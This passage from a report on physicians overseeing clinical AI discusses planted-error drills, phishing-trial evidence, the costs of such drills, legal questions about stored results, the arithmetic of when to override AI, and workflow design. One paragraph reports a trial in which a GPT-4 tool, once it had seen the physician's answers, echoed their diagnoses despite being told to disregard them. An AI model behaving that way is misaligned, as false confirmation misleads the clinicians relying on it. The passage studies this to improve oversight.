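A hospital should tell its physicians that it plants errors, which tools it tests, what it records and who can see the results. Meng and colleagues recommend telling participants how a data breach could affect them, because a leaked result could damage someone's job or reputation. *Simulation-based education* warns that clinicians may feel betrayed by an unannounced actor even if they consented months earlier, so the hospital should repeat the notice regularly.

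Patients also deserve to be told about the testing, because tests that use their real messages expose them to delay and a small risk of harm without being part of their care.

### What simulated phishing suggests about effectiveness

The closest large-scale evidence on whether drills work comes from simulated phishing, in which employers send fake scam emails to their staff. Employees who fall for one usually see a training page immediately, much as physicians are told of their mistake in a reliance drill.

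Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each one eight fake emails. The researchers randomly assigned half of the employees to see a voluntary training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on a fake website. The group assigned to training took 2,730 dangerous actions, about 27% more than the other group's 2,155.

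A survey suggests that one reason is a false sense of security. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said that it made them feel safe and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative. A reliance drill could have the same effect, because a physician whose dangerous draft was blocked might expect the system to block the next one. The message that reveals the error should explain that the block works only on planted errors.

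A trial in a hospital system found that phishing training had a small benefit. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues randomly assigned 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health to five groups and sent each employee one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups saw different kinds of training page when they clicked on a link, and the fifth saw only an error message.

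Employees in the training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the fifth group, so the training prevented about one click for every 59 fake emails. Their odds of failing were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). Few employees studied the material, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

Employees who completed an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of failing than those who received interactive training but did not complete it. Those who completed a session on an ordinary web page did no better afterwards, which suggests that the interactive exercise itself may have helped. However, the employees who finished it may also have been more careful to begin with.

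Whether employees fell for a phishing email depended much more on the email than on their training. Only 1.8% fell for a fake message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. A hospital could therefore raise the share of planted errors its physicians catch just by choosing easier ones. To compare one year with the next, it would need errors of similar difficulty and preferably a control group.

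#### Where the comparison breaks down

Both trials sent the fake emails to every group and compared different responses to a failed test, so neither measured the effect of the tests themselves. If drills work mainly by reminding physicians that any draft could be a test, that benefit would not appear in such a comparison.

Physicians may also learn more from a drill than office staff learn from a phishing test, because the drill bears directly on their work. The reveal can show them a wrong dose in a message they were about to send. However, training pages in San Diego that showed employees the exact email that had fooled them did not clearly work better than generic ones.

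The task is harder for physicians in other ways. An employee can often spot a scam from the sender's address, while a physician may need clinical knowledge to recognise an error. Ignoring a suspicious email also usually does little harm, whereas most drafts from a good AI system are useful, so physicians lose help by ignoring them.

The phishing research also supports using warnings as an alternative to drills. The 15-month trial compared three groups of about the same size. Employees who saw no warnings on the fake emails took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 among those who saw a short warning and 893 among those who saw a detailed one. Warnings on doubtful AI outputs might similarly help more than occasional tests. But the company put these warnings only on fake emails, so they were always right, and a hospital's warnings about AI errors would not be.

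### Learning or punishment

A hospital might attach consequences to drills to make them more effective. A later trial by the same research group offers some support for this. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three fake emails to each of 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland and reported the trial in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*.

Some employees who entered their details on a fake website received an emailed warning the next morning, copied to their manager, that they would have to take training if they failed again. Those who did fail again had to take it. The table covers people who failed at least once.

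| Response to a failed test | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Voluntary training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email copied to the manager | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning email and the training page both reduced repeat failures, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The warning email did lead to significantly fewer clicks on links in the fake emails. Lain's team attributes the benefit to the reminder rather than to the training material. But the email was both a reminder and a mild threat, so we can't tell from the trial whether the manager's involvement helped. A private message might have worked just as well. Rewarding employees with chocolates for correctly reporting a fake email did not help.

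The trial lasted about six weeks, which is too short to show how years of such warnings would affect morale. The 25 employees interviewed were mostly positive about phishing tests, but they had volunteered, and their company had run tests for years. Physicians may be less willing to have their performance examined. When Cheo's team offered clinics a report on their care, 33 of 47 declined it, and only three agreed to let the university publish it.

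Discipline also gives physicians reasons to avoid the test. Hunter and colleagues warn that people might switch to AI systems their employer does not monitor. A physician who pasted patients' messages into a public chatbot would escape the drills but lose the hospital's safeguards, and might expose private information. Others might stop using AI drafts or reject any that looked unusual.

It would also be unfair to discipline physicians for a few missed errors, because seven drills a year provide little evidence about any one physician. If a hospital finds a pattern that endangers patients, it should review the physician's real work before restricting their practice.

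#### Whether stored results could be used in court

In the United States, state peer-review laws generally prevent the confidential work of committees that assess quality of care from being used in malpractice suits, but the laws vary in scope and exceptions. A catch rate that such a committee commissions for its own review is more likely to be protected than one in a manager's spreadsheet.

The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 also protects material that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, a registered body that analyses safety data. It does not cover patients' medical records or information that the hospital keeps separately for other purposes. A hospital that also used the scores to decide promotions could therefore weaken its claim that they are confidential.

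If the results reached a court, they might damage the hospital more than the physician. Missing three of seven planted errors is poor evidence that a physician was careless with a particular patient, and US courts generally restrict the use of past conduct to show that a person acted the same way again. But if a hospital knew that its physicians caught only 40% of the emergencies the AI missed and did nothing, a patient could argue that it had ignored a known danger.

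A hospital that refuses to measure the catch rate may not be protected, because a patient could argue that it should have checked. It is safer to act on bad results and keep names only as long as feedback requires. The hospital should set the deletion date in advance, since deleting results after a patient threatens to sue could itself cause legal trouble. It should also consult a lawyer before the first drill, because these protections depend partly on how it sets up the programme.

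### What the tests would cost

The estimate below is for a hospital with 500 physicians, each of whom reviews 6,600 AI drafts a year. The hospital alters one draft in 1,000, which makes 3,300 drills a year. The times are assumptions because no hospital has published them for a programme like this.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians read the reveal and correct the reply | 3 minutes per drill | 165 |
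| Clinicians write and check new errors | 45 minutes for each of 200 errors | 150 |
| A clinician approves each altered draft | 3 minutes per drill | 165 |
| A clinician follows up each missed error | 10 minutes for each of about 960 errors | 160 |
| Five clinicians oversee the programme | 1 hour each per month | 60 |
| Technical staff maintain the software and analyse results | About 6 hours a week | 300 |
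| **Total** | | **1,000** |

At $150 an hour for clinicians and $60 for technical staff, this comes to about $123,000 a year, or $37 per drill, not counting the cost of building the software. The drills would take about 20 minutes of each physician's time. By the earlier estimate, one simulation session for every physician would take 1,500 hours in total, including an hour of each physician's time.

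The number of drills depends on what the hospital wants to measure. Measuring each physician's catch rate would require the 80 drills per physician estimated earlier, or 40,000 a year, and would take about 6,400 hours even if the hospital wrote no additional errors. The hospital could measure its overall catch rate with 400 drills, for a margin of error of four or five points. These would take fewer than 500 hours, mostly for technical work and oversight, but most physicians would face at most one drill a year and would learn little from it.

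The largest burden might be the extra time physicians spend reading drafts if the drills succeed in making them more careful. The 500 physicians review 3.3 million drafts a year, so one more second on each would add 917 hours a year in total, and ten more seconds would add more than 9,000. The extra time could be worthwhile if it prevented serious harm, but the hospital should count it, and can measure reading time from the software's logs.

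### Over-correction

Physicians who miss a planted error may start to reject good AI drafts too. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining after each drill that AI can also detect illnesses a physician might overlook. This is sensible, but a physician will probably remember the embarrassing mistake better than the explanation.

In the 15-month phishing trial, employees reported 7,191 messages as suspicious, not counting the fake emails, and 3,531 of these were harmless. The trial does not show whether the tests caused these reports, because every group received fake emails. The false alarms were a small burden on the company, since software sorted most of the reports and people had to decide only 689. A hospital has no such software to catch good drafts that physicians reject.

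Replacing rejected drafts takes time. If drills led physicians to discard an extra 1% of their 3.3 million drafts, and each reply took two minutes longer to write from scratch, they would spend another 1,100 hours a year, more than the whole programme takes. If the drafts save no time, which the Dartmouth analysis suggests is possible, discarding them would add less work, but the hospital should then ask why it uses the tool.

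To detect over-correction, the hospital should compare how often physicians discard or substantially rewrite unaltered drafts before and after the drills begin. A change in the software could also make physicians reject more drafts, so the hospital should start the drills in some departments several months before others. Clinicians would then need to review a sample of the rejected drafts to see whether they were good. If physicians in the tested departments reject more good drafts without catching more natural errors, the hospital should stop the drills.

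## When overriding the AI makes care worse

Simulation practice, accuracy figures and seeded cases are meant to improve physicians' overrides, but training physicians to override more often can harm patients. On some tasks the AI is more accurate than the physician. If physicians also cannot tell which of its outputs are wrong, their overrides will replace more right answers than wrong ones.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. They can argue that the AI is not more accurate, or that physicians can identify enough of its errors to make up for the good advice they reject. Whether each premise holds depends on the task, and both were disputed in August 2026.

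### The case for AI without a physician

In a JAMA essay published that month, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla (2026) argue that AI alone will probably give better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI, in five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic diseases. They expect such systems to be ready for some clinical work by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

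Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the studies behind the first premise. In 159 simulated consultations, physician raters judged that Google's conversational system AMIE drew out patients' complaints well 97% of the time, compared with 50% for physicians. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

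At least one of the studies involved real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, versus more than 56 days under standard care. The result is impressive, though the task was narrow and had a measurable target. Part of the gain probably came from patients being able to consult the AI more often than a clinic.

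Emanuel and colleagues base their claim that physicians make a better AI worse mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were more accurate, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) gives a medical example in which GPT-4 alone achieved a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while physicians using it achieved 76%. The essay partly blames algorithm aversion, which is strongest among experts and appears in about three quarters of studies on the subject.

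The essay makes an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians there. Much of the research on overrides comes from radiology, so these critics do not claim that their argument applies to the mammogram readers and the radiologists looking for clots in those studies.

Two of the authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that Curai itself keeps a team of physicians for prescriptions and complicated cases. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most of JAMA's essays are written by people who profit from what they recommend, and he finds it plausible that physicians' overrides could worsen outcomes.

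The authors' interests are a reason to look at which evidence they left out, but not a refutation of their argument. They dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That may be fair, since the models have improved a great deal. But epocrates points out that newer models have also replaced GPT-4 and o3, which the essay relies on. Old results in AI's favour are still informative if AI has only improved since, but they are weaker evidence of how well physicians work with the newer systems.

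### What the studies leave out

In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Southwick (2026) reports the physician Eric Topol's objection that the argument "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Emanuel agrees that few did, and says unsettled rules on regulation, liability and payment are holding back real-world studies. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that the trials it lists suggest rapid progress but do not establish that the systems are safe or effective with real patients.

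Better evidence for the first premise comes from an emergency department in Boston. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a study in which Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview the triage notes from 76 real cases. The model reached the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of them, while two attending physicians did so in 55% and 50%. With only 76 cases, chance could explain the lead over the better physician. The result still makes it hard to argue that AI does well only on cases written for examinations.

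A reader's comment under Prasad's post challenges the second premise. In most of these studies, an expert has already assembled and checked the case, so the physician can correct only the reasoning. On a ward, the physician may be the only one who can notice that a record is wrong or incomplete. In Nevada, Hart objected because he saw a catheter on the patient's body, and no participant reading a written case could have made that objection. Experiments with written cases therefore probably underestimate what physicians can add, but they don't show that this outweighs what is lost when physicians reject good advice.

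In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji warns against treating better performance on a task as better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in which an AI tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The trial shows that a higher score for diagnostic reasoning may not help patients, though it did not test AI on its own because the tool advised clinicians.

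Other critics defend physicians without defending their overrides. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, writes that Emanuel and his co-authors neglect what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. He compares physicians to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also took in parcels and listened to complaints. Yet Wachter accepts that the human sometimes makes a human-AI team's result worse. A physician can explain a grim prognosis kindly without changing the AI's diagnosis.

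EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. That level of support would make the override hard to remove, but it doesn't show how often physicians use it well.

### The arithmetic of a disagreement

In the earlier yes/no example, the AI is right in 95% of cases and the physician in 90%, and their errors are independent. The two disagree in 14% of cases. The physician is right and the AI is wrong in 4.5% of all cases, which is 32% of the disagreements (4.5 ÷ 14).

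If *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the physician's:

Physician's share of disagreements = *h*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

If an AI is right in 95% of cases and a physician in 90%, overriding the AI at every disagreement would lower accuracy to 90%. Tossing a coin each time would lower it to 92.5%. This holds however much their errors overlap, because the cases where only the AI is right outnumber those where only the physician is right by five per 100. On a yes/no question, the less accurate party is therefore right in fewer than half of the disagreements.

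Physicians can still improve on the AI if they choose their overrides well. On a yes/no question, overrides raise accuracy only if physicians reject more wrong outputs than right ones. Since right outputs are much more common, physicians must be far more likely to reject a given wrong output than a given right one.

| AI accuracy | Disagreements in which a 90% accurate physician is right | How many times likelier the physician must be to reject a wrong output than a right one |
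|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 9 |
| 95% | 32% | 19 |
| 99% | 8% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 0.9% | 999 |

The Imperial physicians stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. If every safe dose they stopped counted as an error, their overrides would improve on the AI only if it was right less than 74% of the time. That assumption is too harsh, because their own dose might have been equally good. But the calculation shows that as AI improves, physicians must tell unsafe doses from safe ones more reliably for their overrides to help.

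Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, physicians who correct it are more likely to introduce mistakes than to remove them. The last row of the table supports him. But the diagnostic studies described above found accuracy of 60% to 67% on hard or real cases, which leaves far more errors for a physician to catch. The table does not apply directly to those studies because they used open questions with many possible answers.

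### When the physician should override anyway

The 32% is an average over all disagreements. A physician can usually make a more specific estimate for a particular disagreement, often just from knowing whether it was the AI or the physician who diagnosed the disease. Suppose 10% of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the AI is right about 95% of the sick and 95% of the healthy, while the physician is right about 90% of each.

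| | Disagreements | Physician right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the disease, physician does not | 500 | 405 | 81% |
| AI clears the patient, physician suspects disease | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| All disagreements | 1,400 | 450 | 32% |

Because most patients are healthy, a physician who doubts an AI's flag is usually right, even though she is less accurate than the AI. If she rejected every flag she disagreed with and accepted the AI's result in every case it did not flag, accuracy would rise from 95% to 98.1%.

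Overriding the AI's positive results would still be a bad policy for most serious diseases. The physician would spare 405 healthy patients a false alarm but miss 95 sick patients whom the AI had flagged. That is worthwhile only if missing a case is less than about 4.3 times as bad as raising a false alarm. For a cancer, a second test would be better than an override. Overrides that are usually wrong can still be justified if a missed case is harmful enough. Suspecting disease in patients whom the AI cleared would find 45 sick people but raise 855 false alarms, which makes sense only if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss may well be that much worse if it could be fatal and a false alarm means one more blood test.

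The general rule is to override when

chance the physician is right × harm of wrongly accepting > chance the AI is right × harm of wrongly overriding.

#### Known weak spots

How likely a physician is to be right in a disagreement also depends on whether the AI is known to do badly on that kind of case. Nina Kottler gave the example of a tool that is 95% accurate overall but wrong on 30% of scans blurred by movement. Suppose a physician reads 90% of sharp scans correctly but only 85% of blurred ones, because blur hampers people too. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she will be right in 71% of disagreements over blurred scans but only about 26% of those over sharp ones.

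In an emergency department where a fifth of scans are blurred, a physician who followed her own reading on the blurred scans and the tool's on the sharp ones would raise accuracy from 91%, the tool's accuracy alone, to about 94%. She would only need to know that the tool is weak on blurred scans, which takes no special talent for spotting errors.

#### What the AI cannot see

A fact missing from the AI's data can change the odds just as much. In the example of the 95% accurate AI and the 90% accurate physician, the odds that the physician is right in a disagreement start at 9 to 19. If she notices something ten times as common in disagreements where she is right as in those where the AI is right, her odds rise to 90 to 19, and she is right about 83% of the time. A fact only a little more than twice as common would make the odds even. The catheter that Hart saw was presumably much stronger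 evidence than that against giving fluids.

The objection is therefore a decisive one against training that tells physicians to trust themselves more. It is much weaker against training that teaches them where a tool fails and what information it lacks, because that training makes a larger share of their overrides correct. But physicians can easily persuade themselves that a patient is an exception, so hospitals should check afterwards whether the overrides that physicians justified with information the tool lacked turned out better than the rest.

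### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

Philosophers have debated what physicians should do when an AI disagrees with them. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) compare three answers and reject each as a general rule.

When a physician and an AI disagree, one option is for the physician to defer to the AI. Bjerring and Busch argue that practitioners' duty to follow the evidence requires them to adopt the verdict of an AI that outperforms them, though they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred care. Grote and Berens consider deference reasonable even if the AI and the physician are similarly confident, since developers have probably trained and tested the algorithm on the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues reply that researchers often exaggerate AI's accuracy, and that accuracy is only one consideration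 in choosing a treatment.

Pozzi and colleagues find that many laws and guidelines require that a human be able to reverse an AI's decision. These texts rarely say when a physician should use that power. Pozzi and colleagues describe a 2015 accident at the Alton Towers theme park, in which a person overruled a rollercoaster's computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They found few documented cases of patients harmed because someone overruled an AI, and suspect that researchers have hardly looked for them.

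Kempt and Nagel propose that a second physician decide whenever the AI contradicts the first. Pozzi and colleagues object that this takes time an emergency may not allow, and that the second physician may disagree with both the first physician and the AI. Such a three-way disagreement is impossible on a yes/no question, and the calculated benefit of the proposal can then be large.

In the running example, the AI and the physician disagree on 140 of 1,000 cases. A second physician who is also 90% accurate, makes independent errors and judges only the disputed cases would decide 126 of them correctly. Adding the 855 cases that the AI and the first physician both got right brings accuracy to 98.1%, compared with 95% for the AI alone. Two physicians who are each less accurate than the AI can therefore still improve on it.

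Whether the second physician errs independently of the first matters much more here than it did for the 32%. If both make exactly the same mistakes, accuracy falls to 90%. To beat the AI, the second physician has to be right in more than 68% of disputed cases. A hospital could measure this rate on past cases before adopting the rule. The second physician should judge without knowing which answer came from the AI.

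#### A case with no single right answer

Pozzi and colleagues' own hypothetical example is harder than a yes/no question. A 75-year-old patient with kidney disease and a history of bleeding has a small clot in the lung. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. The guidelines allow either choice. The AI compares the patient with similar ones in its data, while Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and hear their fear of bleeding.

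They suggest that the disagreement might lead Dr Parker to reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, and they regard prompting this kind of rethinking as the main value of disagreement. They recommend finding out whether the two sides differ over the evidence, how much weight to give it, or what matters to the patient. They reject any standard protocol for resolving disagreements.

Their analysis shows why the 32% does not apply to many treatment decisions. If the patient would rather accept a small risk from the clot than a risk of bleeding, there is no hidden correct answer for the AI to find. A compromise between two opinions is not necessarily safer, because a short course of treatment could expose the patient to bleeding and still leave the clot undertreated. Pozzi and colleagues make an ethical argument using an invented system, and only a trial could show whether physicians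 who reconsider in this way make better choices.

They also warn that a physician and an AI can make the same mistake, and each then seems to confirm the other. In the running example with independent errors, the physician and the AI agree on 860 of 1,000 cases and are both wrong in five of those (0.6%). If all of the AI's errors are also the physician's, they agree on 950 cases and are both wrong in 50 of those (5.3%). Seeking a second opinion only when the two disagree would miss all of these shared errors.

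### Who answers for the AI's mistakes

Another objection to training is that it is unfair to doctors. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Doctors who are already at the limit of their time and attention must also judge opaque systems, and they end up with final responsibility for those systems' safety.

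Training could make this worse, because once a hospital has certified that its physicians can catch AI errors, a vendor can more easily blame a missed error on the physician and has less reason to fix the software. The risk is probably greatest where regulation is weakest. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, while emergency departments often build their own risk scores and primary care often uses general-purpose generative AI, both of which often escape regulation.

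Price's analysis of clinicians' oversight reaches a similar conclusion. As The Regulatory Review describes it, he expects medical schools to improve physicians' general knowledge of AI but thinks automation bias will continue to impair their judgement under pressure. Rushed care, which is most common where funding is poor, leaves little time for careful checking, and training cannot give physicians more of it.

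People usually reply that somebody has to check the AI. Even Emanuel says that AI will inevitably make mistakes, and that hospitals will need doctors who can work without it during a power failure or cyberattack. Current liability and payment rules are also based on having a responsible clinician.

These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't all support an override at every decision. Preparing for a cyberattack requires practice without AI. A specialist team could audit a sample of outputs for errors each month, with more time per case than a physician has on the ward. The case for a bedside check is strongest when the physician has information the AI lacks and a mistake would do harm before an audit could find it.

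A hospital can train its physicians without taking on the whole burden of dealing with the AI's errors. It could report to the vendor every kind of error that physicians miss in drills or real work, and the contract could require the vendor to correct each one or warn users about it. The training would then also help improve the product.

### Changing the workflow instead

If physicians struggle to judge AI outputs, a hospital could change how and when the outputs appear. This may help more people at less cost than a training course, because a software change reaches every user.

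#### Whether the AI or the physician goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared two orders in which a physician and an AI could assess a case. They recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and gave each an hour to work through up to six written cases. A customised version of GPT-4 analysed each case and could then list where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

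One group of physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could then revise those answers. The second group's first answers were the baseline without AI.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
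| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its analysis first or second. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, and neither was the AI's small lead over the physicians who used it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

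These results complicate the JAMA essay's claim. The 92% and 76% quoted above come from an earlier trial by the same research group, which used the same cases and scoring but an unmodified chatbot. In that trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' performance. In the new trial, the AI alone did no better than before, but physicians came much closer to matching it. How far physicians fall short of the AI seems to depend partly on the tool's design, though the later participants were also more used to generative AI. Physicians in the new trial still did not beat the AI alone, so it gives no evidence that their overrides added anything on these cases.

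The AI's analysis was also less independent when physicians answered first. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of cases for whether the analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when it had already received the physician's answers, although it had been instructed to disregard them. An AI that copies the physician makes false confirmation more likely. To prevent this, the software should analyse the case before it receives the physician's opinion and keep the result hidden until the physician has answered.

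Showing the AI second would also preserve a record of the physician's first judgement. However, the trial gives some reason to show the AI first when it is much more accurate than its users, because its influence then usually helps. That influence also makes physicians more vulnerable to the AI's errors, and the trial did not plant errors to measure this. Even when physicians saw the AI second, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of 146 cases after they consulted it, and rose in 52.

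Software can also decide which cases need a physician. Everett and colleagues describe work by Wilder and colleagues (2020), who trained a system for detecting the spread of breast cancer to concentrate on cases that pathologists find hard and to defer to pathologists where their expertise helps. Such a system applies the lesson about weak spots automatically, provided that its weak spots remain the ones its developers found.

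#### Keeping the AI's result on file and marking the image

Two smaller changes concern the record and the screen. In an experiment between 2020 and 2022, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for a possible growth in the lung. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results they believed came from real AI systems, but the researchers had made the results wrong in 12 cases.

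In some sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another they said it would be deleted. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious region whenever the AI called an image abnormal. The analysis covers five radiologists and excludes one who realized the cover story was false.

| | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly cleared the image | False alarms when the AI wrongly flagged it |
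|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results misled the radiologists in every version of the study. Telling them that the AI's result would be deleted slightly reduced false alarms, but the reduction in missed cancers was not statistically significant. The radiologists may have felt safer disagreeing with the AI when there would be no record of it. Their fear of a record has some basis, since mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly when the AI had found what they missed.

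The radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, which is surprising because images that the AI had cleared had no box. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved effort that the radiologists could then put into the cleared ones. Practice could also explain the result, because the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had already seen the same images three times. The benefit needs confirmation because the study had only four wrongly cleared images and five radiologists.

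These changes mostly supplement training. Even with the best version, radiologists missed over seven times as many cancers on images the AI had wrongly cleared as they had without AI, so they would still need to learn how to search cleared images. Instructors can also use a box to guide training, because it helps them see whether a trainee who rejected a flag had looked at the right place.

Deleting the AI's result might free physicians to disagree with it, but the hospital would lose the data it needs to compare their decisions with the AI's and tell them later which were right. A better way to reduce their fear of disagreeing would be to keep the result, record the tool's error rates beside it and let physicians note in one line why they disagreed.
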